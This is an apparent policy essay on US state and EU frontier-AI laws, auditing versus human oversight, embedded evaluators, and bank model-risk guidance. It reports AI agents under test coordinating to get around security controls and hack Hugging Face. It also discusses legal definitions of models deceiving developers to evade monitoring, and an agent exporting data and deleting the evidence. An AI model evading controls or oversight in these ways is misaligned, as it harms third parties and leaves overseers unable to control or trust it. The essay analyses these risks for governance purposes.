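California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

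According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A company with weak safeguards could therefore comply by describing them accurately and following them.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Large developers send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the copy of the bill posted by the law firm Sidley. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

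New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a rather different bill in 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the thresholds are now materially the same as California's, but New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York a threshold of 100 people instead of 50, which matches the bill before its amendment.)

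Both laws require large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires them to hire any. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. Advocates kept pushing for outside audits, but the requirement did not survive in either of the later laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

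### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require the audit. Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Most of its duties are copied from California's and New York's laws. A company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

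The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

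These independence rules are looser than the EU's rules for large platforms. The Illinois law sets no waiting period between auditing a developer and selling it other services, and it lets one firm audit the same developer indefinitely. The developer also chooses the auditor, so it could replace a strict firm with a more lenient one, as X was free to do after its first platform audit.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. The law does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that checking a safety claim requires tests on the model, but the developer could reply that its own test records are enough.

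The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out its framework and given them enough power
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the names of those who worked on it, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature

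Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The law is unclear about whether the state can read the unredacted report. One provision gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions". Another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which suggests that they may sometimes have one. If they see only the redacted version that the public sees, the developer decides how much of the report its regulator can read.

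### What an Illinois audit can miss

The auditor checks compliance with "this Section" of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. Law firms have summarised the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to say whether the developer reported them in time. The auditor could still look at incidents indirectly, since the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

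The developer also writes much of the standard it has to meet. Suppose its framework calls for extra safeguards once a model can complete 80% of the steps in a simulated attack on a power grid. If the model completes 75%, the auditor can confirm that the developer followed its framework, but the law does not require a judgment on whether 80% was a sensible threshold. The EU's platform audits have the same weakness when auditors rely on a platform's own benchmarks.

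Timing also limits the first audits, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who starts that spring will have only a few months of compliance to examine. The law sets no deadline for finishing the report.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The first time a developer skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework, the penalty can reach $1 million, and each later violation can cost it as much as $3 million. A bad audit verdict is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost about the same amount. The first fine alone would therefore give a company little reason to commission its first audit, though a damaged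 reputation or the larger fine the following year might persuade it.

### Standards and a register for auditors

California has tried to supply some of the auditing standards that AI safety still lacks. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) describes two bills on independent, third-party assessments of AI systems and models. SB 813 deals with the standards for these assessments, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026.

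Both bills regulate the people who offer audits but don't require any company to have one. They are meant to help developers who want an audit, or who need one in Illinois, identify qualified firms. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would also have let the public report misconduct by registered auditors to a state agency. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier.

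Virginia legislators considered a related bill, HB 797, on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI systems under arrangements set by the state.

Agreeing on methods before requiring audits should make the reports easier to compare. But when audits are voluntary, as in California, the standards may attract few auditors, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Illinois requires audits but has not set standards for them, so an auditor working there could adopt California's.

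### Outside evaluation in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

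A voluntary EU code of practice explains how to comply. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own tests. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Illinois does not excuse developers because of a shortage of evaluators.

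These evaluations usually measure what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone make a biological weapon, so they are not audits on their own.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the provider. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or broader access, including to source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

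The AI Office can therefore examine a model and start the process of removing it from the EU market, whereas an Illinois auditor can only report. But the Office does not monitor any company continuously, and removing a model from the EU market does not stop its developer from training it further or using it internally in California.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents had coordinated and got around security controls. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it did not adequately secure and monitor the models during testing.

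It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, or whether any other incident of the past year met the law's reporting threshold, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary company reports.

The doubt comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which Illinois has copied. It covers four kinds of event:

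- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

As far as is publicly known, the attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so the items that require death or injury do not apply. A computer intrusion would have to do over $1 billion in damage to count as a catastrophe. The remaining item is deception, but the law excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running a test, so whether this item applies depends on what the test was for and whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only broke through its controls. A similar attack in Illinois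 next year would raise the same doubt.

A yearly audit would have been too slow to stop the attack. If an auditor visited every March and agents broke out in July, the next visit would be eight months later. The March visit before the breakout might still have helped. Illinois requires each framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, so the auditor could have checked whether the company isolated its test systems as promised. If the auditor had found a gap and the company had closed it, the agents would have had a harder time getting out.

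### What AB 1 would add

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the first day of California's new legislative session. It would add safety requirements to SB 53 and assign someone to enforce them. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also expand the definition of a critical incident to cover the recent cases in which developers lost control of their models.

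The bill would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU. A company would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on research and development of frontier AI, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could no longer avoid that category by staying below the revenue threshold. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk.

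Large developers would have to accept "embedded evaluators", outside examiners whom the state assigns to work inside the company. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one. According to Newsweek, these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release.

| Rule | Who examines the developer | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who can order a model to stop under the rule |
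|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No required outsider | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No required outsider | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | A yearly auditor chosen by the developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nobody |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Outside evaluators under the voluntary code; the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission, for the EU market |
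| California AB 1, proposed | Evaluators assigned by the state | 24 hours; 1 hour if lives are at risk | Cal OES |

A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the figures. The bill would also let Cal OES limit the computing power a company devotes to frontier research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but calls SB 27 much more aggressive, and also mentions SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

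### Whether an embedded evaluator audits or oversees

PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) calls the evaluators auditors, while Bauer-Kahan's summary describes their work as independent oversight. Both terms partly fit. The evaluators come from outside and examine how the company manages risk, as auditors do, but they stay at the company after an auditor would have left. They could therefore see a dangerous test while the company was still planning it.

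But embedded evaluators would not exercise human oversight of the models. Bauer-Kahan and Newsweek both say that Cal OES would issue the emergency orders, and neither describes a power for evaluators to halt a model. The evaluators' role best fits what Cullen and Brennan call monitoring, which means watching the work directly without being able to act on it.

AB 1 would therefore divide oversight between an evaluator and Cal OES. The evaluator could notice that agents were leaving a test environment, but Cal OES would have to decide whether to order a halt, and the company would have to carry out the order. If the evaluator took two hours to understand what was happening, Cal OES took four to decide, and the company took one to comply, the agents would have seven more hours to act. The company's own engineers would remain the first safeguard, because they could stop the test within minutes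 of noticing the problem.

The state's power matters most when a company knows about a danger and does not want to stop. A developer racing a competitor might decide to keep training a model that had already escaped once. An auditor could criticise this decision in a report the following year, but Cal OES could reverse it. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the bill would "empower our government to shut them down if the risks are too high".

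Such a power can also do damage. If Cal OES misread an alarm and suspended a model that earned $12 billion a year, the developer would lose about $230 million a week, and hospitals or banks that relied on the model could lose access without warning. Because of these consequences, a state office may also be too cautious to use the power. An evaluator who understands the model well could help with both problems, but only if officials trust the evaluator's judgement enough to act on it quickly.

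### Too few auditors

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to leave few firms eligible to conduct audits in the short term. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits or the required independence. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so demand could come from many places at once.

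MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build expertise. That is a short time to create a profession, and the first audits may go to firms that are still learning how to do them.

Embedded evaluators could make the shortage worse. Suppose ten developers qualify. If a team of five can audit a company in three months, three teams, or 15 people, could audit all ten every year. Keeping one evaluator on duty at each company day and night would take about 50 people, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people working 35 hours each. Covering only office hours would take far fewer people, but no evaluator would be on duty when AI agents run overnight.

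The cost looks less serious. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that continuous examination would cost each company several million dollars a year. Relative to budget, the burden would be heaviest for the smallest developers the bill covers. A $5 million cost would be 5% of the research budget of a developer that had just passed the bill's $100 million threshold, but only 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion.

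Critics often say that safety rules favour large companies, which can afford to comply. Mowshowitz expects to hear this objection again and replies that AB 1 places meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories, so it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His reply is convincing for small start-ups, which the strictest rules would not cover, but less so for a new competitor just above the threshold.

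### Secrecy and capture

Developers have secrets worth stealing, including the models themselves. An embedded evaluator who works inside a company for a year will learn more of these secrets than an auditor who reads selected documents for a few weeks, and could leak them or take them to a competitor. Illinois lets developers control how auditors handle documents. Similar rules could apply to embedded evaluators, but an evaluator who cannot take notes or consult a colleague would struggle to explain an emergency to the state.

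Secrecy also affects how far the public can rely on the results. Readers of a redacted Illinois report can still see the verdict and the methods. An embedded evaluator's work may leave no public record unless the law requires one, since most of its value lies in private warnings. The bill's power to order disclosure of information about an incident would help only after something had gone wrong.

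Resident examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine, a problem known as capture. They work alongside the staff, depend on them for information and may hope to work for the company later. US bank regulators have long had examiners in the largest banks. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She had secretly recorded meetings, and she said her superiors wanted her to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings still led to a Senate hearing on whether examiners were too deferential to banks.

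Nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and normally moves them to another site after seven years at most. The inspectors do not run the plant or give orders to its operators, but the commission can order a shutdown. AB 1 would divide the work similarly. But a reactor's design changes slowly and the commission has its own engineers, while Cal OES would have to find experts on models that change every few months.

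State assignment removes one source of capture because the company cannot replace an evaluator it dislikes, whereas it could replace an Illinois auditor. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a developer would address some of the remaining risk, but rotation would remove people just as they came to understand the company.

### Attempts to override the states

AB 1 has not yet had a vote. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. For the bill to become law, both houses must pass it and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, must sign it. Bonta sponsors the bill, and Mowshowitz reports that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and that some OpenAI employees, speaking for themselves, have praised it.

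Congress could override the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would set up a federal framework and block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after it took effect. No one has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on 3 January. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. If it took effect in mid-2027 and covered SB 315, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until mid-2030.

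Earlier federal attempts to block state AI laws have failed or had limited effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed SB 315 even though the administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

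The laws already passed give fairly weak support to the argument for preemption that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. Latham & Watkins advise developers that they can meet Illinois's rules on frameworks, transparency and incidents with modest changes to what they already do for California and New York. The audit is the only new requirement. AB 1 would make the differences between states much larger, because it would introduce embedded evaluators and a power to suspend a model's training, which no other state has.

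Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply with federal rules instead if those rules include mandatory independent audits and the state's emergency management agency finds them substantially equivalent or stricter. The existing federal scheme, a government review of new frontier models set up by an executive order in June 2026, would not qualify because developers can decline to take part.

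## When one can replace the other, and how they work together

Lawmakers deciding whether to require oversight or audits need to know how much harm each would prevent, and so do organisations that have no legal duty to use either. The amount depends largely on the kind of mistake the system makes.

### A fault that shows in individual files

Suppose an update makes the benefits agency's screening system count holiday pay as regular monthly income. The system now wrongly refuses 200 more people a month, so its monthly refusals rise from 4,000 to 4,200. These numbers are invented.

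First, suppose no caseworker reviews the refusals and an auditor visits once a year. The update could arrive at any time between two audits, so on average the fault has been running for six months when the auditor comes. The report takes another three months, and the agency then fixes the fault at once. On average, the fault lasts nine months and causes 1,800 wrong refusals.

Now add caseworkers who catch a quarter of the wrong refusals before the letters go out. Over the same nine months they correct 450 and leave 1,350. More generally, if T is the number of months between audits and c is the share of errors that caseworkers catch, the number of wrong refusals that reach applicants is

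200 × (T/2 + 3) × (1 − c)

| Time between audits | No review | 10% caught | 25% caught | 50% caught | 75% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,250 | 1,500 | 750 |
| 12 months | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,350 | 900 | 450 |
| 6 months | 1,200 | 1,080 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 3 months | 900 | 810 | 675 | 450 | 225 |
| 1 month | 700 | 630 | 525 | 350 | 175 |

Even monthly audits leave 700 wrong refusals if nobody reviews the refusals individually, because 600 happen during the three months the auditor takes to write the report. Caseworkers who caught more than two-thirds of the errors would do better than any schedule of audits with that delay, but few experiments suggest that people catch so many. If caseworkers caught 13.6% of the errors, the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, about 1,555 wrong refusals would still get through with a yearly audit.

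Without an audit, caseworkers who catch a quarter of the errors let 150 wrong refusals through every month for as long as the fault lasts. After a year that comes to 1,800, the same as with a yearly audit and no caseworkers. The caseworkers could stop many more wrong refusals by reporting the pattern. If they noticed after two months that they kept correcting holiday pay, and the agency had the software fixed, only 300 wrong refusals would reach applicants.

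The table overstates how well audits work because it assumes that auditors always find the fault. If each yearly audit had an 80% chance of finding it, the fault would last three months longer on average and cause 2,400 wrong refusals without caseworkers. Timing also matters, because a fault that starts the day after the auditor's visit runs for 15 months.

### A difference that no single file reveals

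Suppose the update instead changes how the system treats applications with incomplete evidence, which the benefit rules let the agency grant or refuse. Each month, 1,000 people in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one submit such applications. The system refuses 600 of the northern applications and 400 of the southern ones. At the southern rate, it would refuse 200 fewer northern applications a month.

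A caseworker who opens a northern file sees that the evidence is incomplete and the rules permit a refusal, and signs the refusal. Another hour with the file would not change the decision. Counting refusals would not show whether the system refuses northern applicants at a higher rate, because caseworkers never see the applications it grants. The north may have more refusals only because more people there applied.

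An auditor can sample 100 of these applications from each district, including granted ones, and would expect about 60 refusals in one sample and 40 in the other. If the system treated both districts alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons.

Northerners might be sending in weaker evidence, so the gap does not prove that the system is unfair. The auditor would next compare people who were missing the same documents. Nobody can say which 200 of the 600 northerners lost out, so to repair the damage the agency would have to decide all 600 cases again under one rule. With yearly audits, the difference would again last nine months on average, and the caseworkers would not reduce the 1,800 extra refusals.

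### When each works better

The most important factor is whether a mistake is visible in a single case. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second reviewer can catch an error the first overlooks, but not if both lack the understanding needed to recognize it. Their example is AI-written changes to complex software. Even a program's developers often cannot tell what a change will do, so watching the changes as they are made is not meaningful oversight, though tests of the finished program may reveal the problem.

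Audits are more useful when decisions can be reversed. If the agency can reopen a refusal and pay the arrears, an audit that comes nine months late still helps the people who were refused. If paying arrears undoes 80% of the harm, reopening all 1,800 files would still leave as much harm as 360 uncorrected refusals. But arrears do not help someone who has already lost a home because of the refusal, and no audit can restore the only copy of a database that an AI agent has deleted. When a harmful action cannot be undone, a person or an automated control has to stop it beforehand.

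How fast a system acts limits how closely people can supervise it. A caseworker has until Friday's post to stop a refusal, but a car's fuel injection system, another of Manheim and Homewood's examples, works far too fast for anyone to supervise each action. Engineers set its limits in advance, and an auditor can check that they hold. Audits also suit harm that builds up slowly, such as scores that drift by half a point a month, because people who watch every day get used to each small change.

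Audits are more practical than reviewing every case when a system makes many decisions. Ten times as many refusals would take caseworkers ten times as long to review, but an auditor could still check a random sample of 300 files in 75 hours and have almost the same confidence about the error rate. Human review works better when there are few decisions. A charity that uses software to rank 30 grant applications a year can read every one in a day or two, but an auditor could detect only a very large difference between groups from 30 results.

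The charity could therefore reasonably rely on oversight alone. A company whose software sorts customer emails into queues could rely on audits alone, since a misplaced email causes a day's delay and staff can forward it. Manheim and Homewood think some uses need neither, such as a text adventure game built on an AI model that has its own content filters, but they warn that developers can easily call a product harmless without thinking about it.

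The hardest systems to supervise make many decisions quickly, and their mistakes are irreversible and hard to see. Manheim and Homewood accept that meaningful supervision is not always possible. They would require the developer or deployer to argue that its methods are sufficient for the particular risk, and saying that "a human is in the loop" would not be enough. Without a good argument, the remaining options are to restrict what the system can do or not to use it.

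### What an auditor can learn from override records

An auditor can use the agency's own records to estimate what share of errors its caseworkers catch. In the holiday-pay example, assuming the system makes no other mistakes, caseworkers reviewed 4,200 refusals in one month and changed 60. The auditor checks those 60 against the benefit rules and finds that 50 changes were right and 10 were wrong. The auditor then decides a random tenth of the other 4,140 cases afresh and finds that 15 of the 414 refusals were wrong. That suggests about 150 wrong refusals among those the caseworkers left unchanged, so they caught 50 of roughly 200 errors, or about a quarter.

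The override count could not reveal this on its own, and deciding the sample of signed files afresh takes the auditor over 100 hours.

The auditor needs the log to record not only the final decision but also the system's original result, the information on the caseworker's screen, the caseworker's reason for any change and the time spent on the file. The auditor could also use the times to check whether someone signed 80 refusals in the last ten minutes of a shift.

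AI agents need more detailed logs, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Together, these steps could be a theft followed by the destruction of the evidence. Sirkkavaara proposes that, for each important action, the system record which agent attempted it, whether the system allowed it, and why. Each entry would also include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone altered an old entry, the later codes would no longer match.

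Sirkkavaara promotes a software tool that does this, but an organisation that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every code, unless it regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider. Remy Wehrung, replying on the forum, objected that logs of actions draw attention away from the earlier question of why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung also worried that the monitoring software might become another black box. Sirkkavaara agreed that someone has to justify the permissions, but argued that outsiders can check the justification only if they can see how the agent used them. On this view, the log provides evidence that somebody else still has to judge.

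Logs can also be misleading. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, in which software sends officers to areas where it expects crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so the new data seem to confirm the prediction even if it was wrong. An auditor who used only those records would repeat the mistake.

Audit findings help overseers in return. Suppose the auditor reports the holiday-pay fault and the software supplier needs four months to fix it. If 500 refused applicants a month have holiday pay on their records, properly checking their files takes 125 hours a month, about one caseworker's review time. Caseworkers who know what to look for might catch 80% of the errors, correcting 160 a month instead of 50. To address the north–south difference, they would need a different instruction, such as a single written rule for which missing documents justify a refusal.

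### Checklists and experiments

An auditor needs a test to judge the oversight itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests for Article 14 of the AI Act. Checklists are at one end of the range. An auditor might tick off that the overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that a stop button exists.

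Checklists take little effort, and auditors can use them to find agencies with no stop button. But Langer and colleagues warn that checklists may lead auditors to assume that oversight works without ensuring that it does. There is also no clear point at which a checklist is complete, because auditors could always add items on the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts, and it is unclear how often to repeat one.

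Experiments are at the other end. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad results, intervene when they should and make the right corrections. Experiments can also compare two ways of organising the work, such as two kinds of explanation on the screen.

Experiments measure what the law requires, but Langer and colleagues expect them to take a lot of expertise in psychology and research methods. The results may not apply in another workplace. An organisation might have to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff, and reliable conclusions often require several studies.

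They give no cost figures, but the benefits agency can roughly estimate the work involved. Suppose it hides 100 invented applications with known errors among its refusals, and each takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to review. The test takes 125 hours, plus time to analyse the results. If the caseworkers catch 25 of the errors, the agency can be fairly confident that they catch between about 17% and 35% of errors of this kind, a range narrow enough to show that the oversight is weak.

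Comparing two screen designs takes far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 25% to 35%, the agency would need about 325 planted files for each design, or more than 800 hours of writing and reviewing. A software supplier with 500 customers could do this more easily than any one of them, although it would be testing caseworkers it does not employ.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist gives no clear answer. Each caseworker at the agency has 3.6 minutes per file, which would be a sensible reason to run an experiment.

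Some requirements are hard to check with either method. The agency knows which planted files contain a wrong income figure, but experts disagree about what counts as a fair result, so a file planted to test fairness may have no correct answer. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

Writing the arrangement down beforehand makes such excuses harder. Manheim and Homewood propose a short record for each method of supervision, listing the risks it addresses, what people do, the conditions it depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it. An auditor can later compare the record with what happened and see whether the oversight is out of date. For example, oversight of a self-driving car may depend on a passenger who can take the wheel, and that condition fails once the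 operator uses the car to transport children.

### How banks combine monitoring, validation and audit

Banks have used models to set loan terms and measure risk for decades, and their US regulators developed a way to combine continuous checks with periodic ones. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divided the work between three groups. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

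- The business unit that uses a model is responsible for using it properly, and the bank monitors the model's performance while it is in use.
- Validators, who generally did not build the model and do not use it, check its design, its monitoring and how its predictions turned out. Risk-control staff can restrict a model's use.
- Internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs, without repeating the work.

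Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to default on a loan. Loan officers override the model to approve 500 people whose estimated 10% chance of default would have led to refusal. Two years later, only 2% have defaulted. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would track these overrides and treat the result as a sign that the model needed revising. Internal auditors would check that the validators had looked at the figures and had enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Mistaken refusals are harder to measure, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

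The regulators called the underlying principle "effective challenge" and thought it required incentives, competence and influence. They did not expect a model's users to challenge it enough, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The benefits agency has the same problem if its managers have to keep spending down, since wrongly refusing claims saves money.

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new guidance keeps the three-part structure in a looser form.

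| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Overrides | Banks should document and analyse them | Not mentioned under monitoring |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Generally does so, where the bank gives it a part |
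| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, attributes it to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Fixed yearly reviews waste effort on models that hardly change or matter, but they also protect validators from managers who would rather postpone the review.

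The exclusion left banks without model guidance for the newest systems. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for AI in general, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework connects human oversight, monitoring, testing and internal audit, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

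According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may base the level of human involvement on a system's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of work. They may monitor rare, damaging events as well as average performance, and may check systems that change quickly more often. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

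Outside scrutiny may also be narrowing. In August the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited their reviews of past activity (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners might now give less attention to an AI tool that treated some customers badly without threatening the bank's finances.

The three-part structure does not always prevent failures. In 2012, a year after the first guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades. The bank's own investigation found that its reviewers had approved a new risk model despite its weaknesses, and that a spreadsheet error had made the trades look safer than they were.

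Banks also have an incentive to find such errors, because they lose money when a model underestimates risk. The 2026 guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences. A benefits agency lacks that incentive, because a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. An agency that copied the structure would need some other pressure, such as a regulator or published results, to act on its validators' findings.

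### Continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, software tests an organisation's results as they come in, and the auditor reports every few weeks instead of once a year. Suppose the benefits agency's auditor tests the refusal rate at the end of each month. On average, the holiday-pay fault would start mid-month, so the first full month of faulty results would end six weeks later. If the auditor then took two weeks to report, the fault would last two months and cause 400 wrong refusals instead of 1,800.

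Testing more often would not help much. The fault raises the refusal rate from 40% to 42%. A rise that large would almost never occur by chance over a month's 10,000 decisions, but it would occur about once a year in weekly tests of 2,500 decisions and nearly one day in five in daily tests of 500. An auditor who responded to every such daily rise would soon send false alarms, and caseworkers would learn to ignore them.

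Continuous auditing also speeds up only the tests that somebody thought to include. A monthly check of the overall refusal rate would miss the north–south difference if refusals rose in one district and fell by the same amount in the other. The auditor would have to compare districts to catch it, and compare age groups, languages and types of income to catch similar differences. Each added comparison would produce more false alarms.

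An auditor loses independence when it sets the alarm thresholds, tells the agency about each alarm and suggests a fix, because it has then become part of the agency's controls. If the thresholds are too loose, the auditor has to criticise its own choices in the yearly verdict. The agency may also cut its own monitoring because the auditor's software is already running. Evaluators embedded at AI developers face a similar risk to their independence.

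Under the 2011 bank guidance, internal auditors who did validation work were not to take part in assessing the overall framework. The benefits agency could apply the same rule by having its own staff, or one firm, run the monthly tests and hiring a different firm for the yearly audit. The agency would have to pay two sets of people, and the auditing firm would still be slow. But that firm could check the monthly testing by feeding a month of results with a known fault into a copy of the monitoring software and timing how long it took anyone to report the fault.
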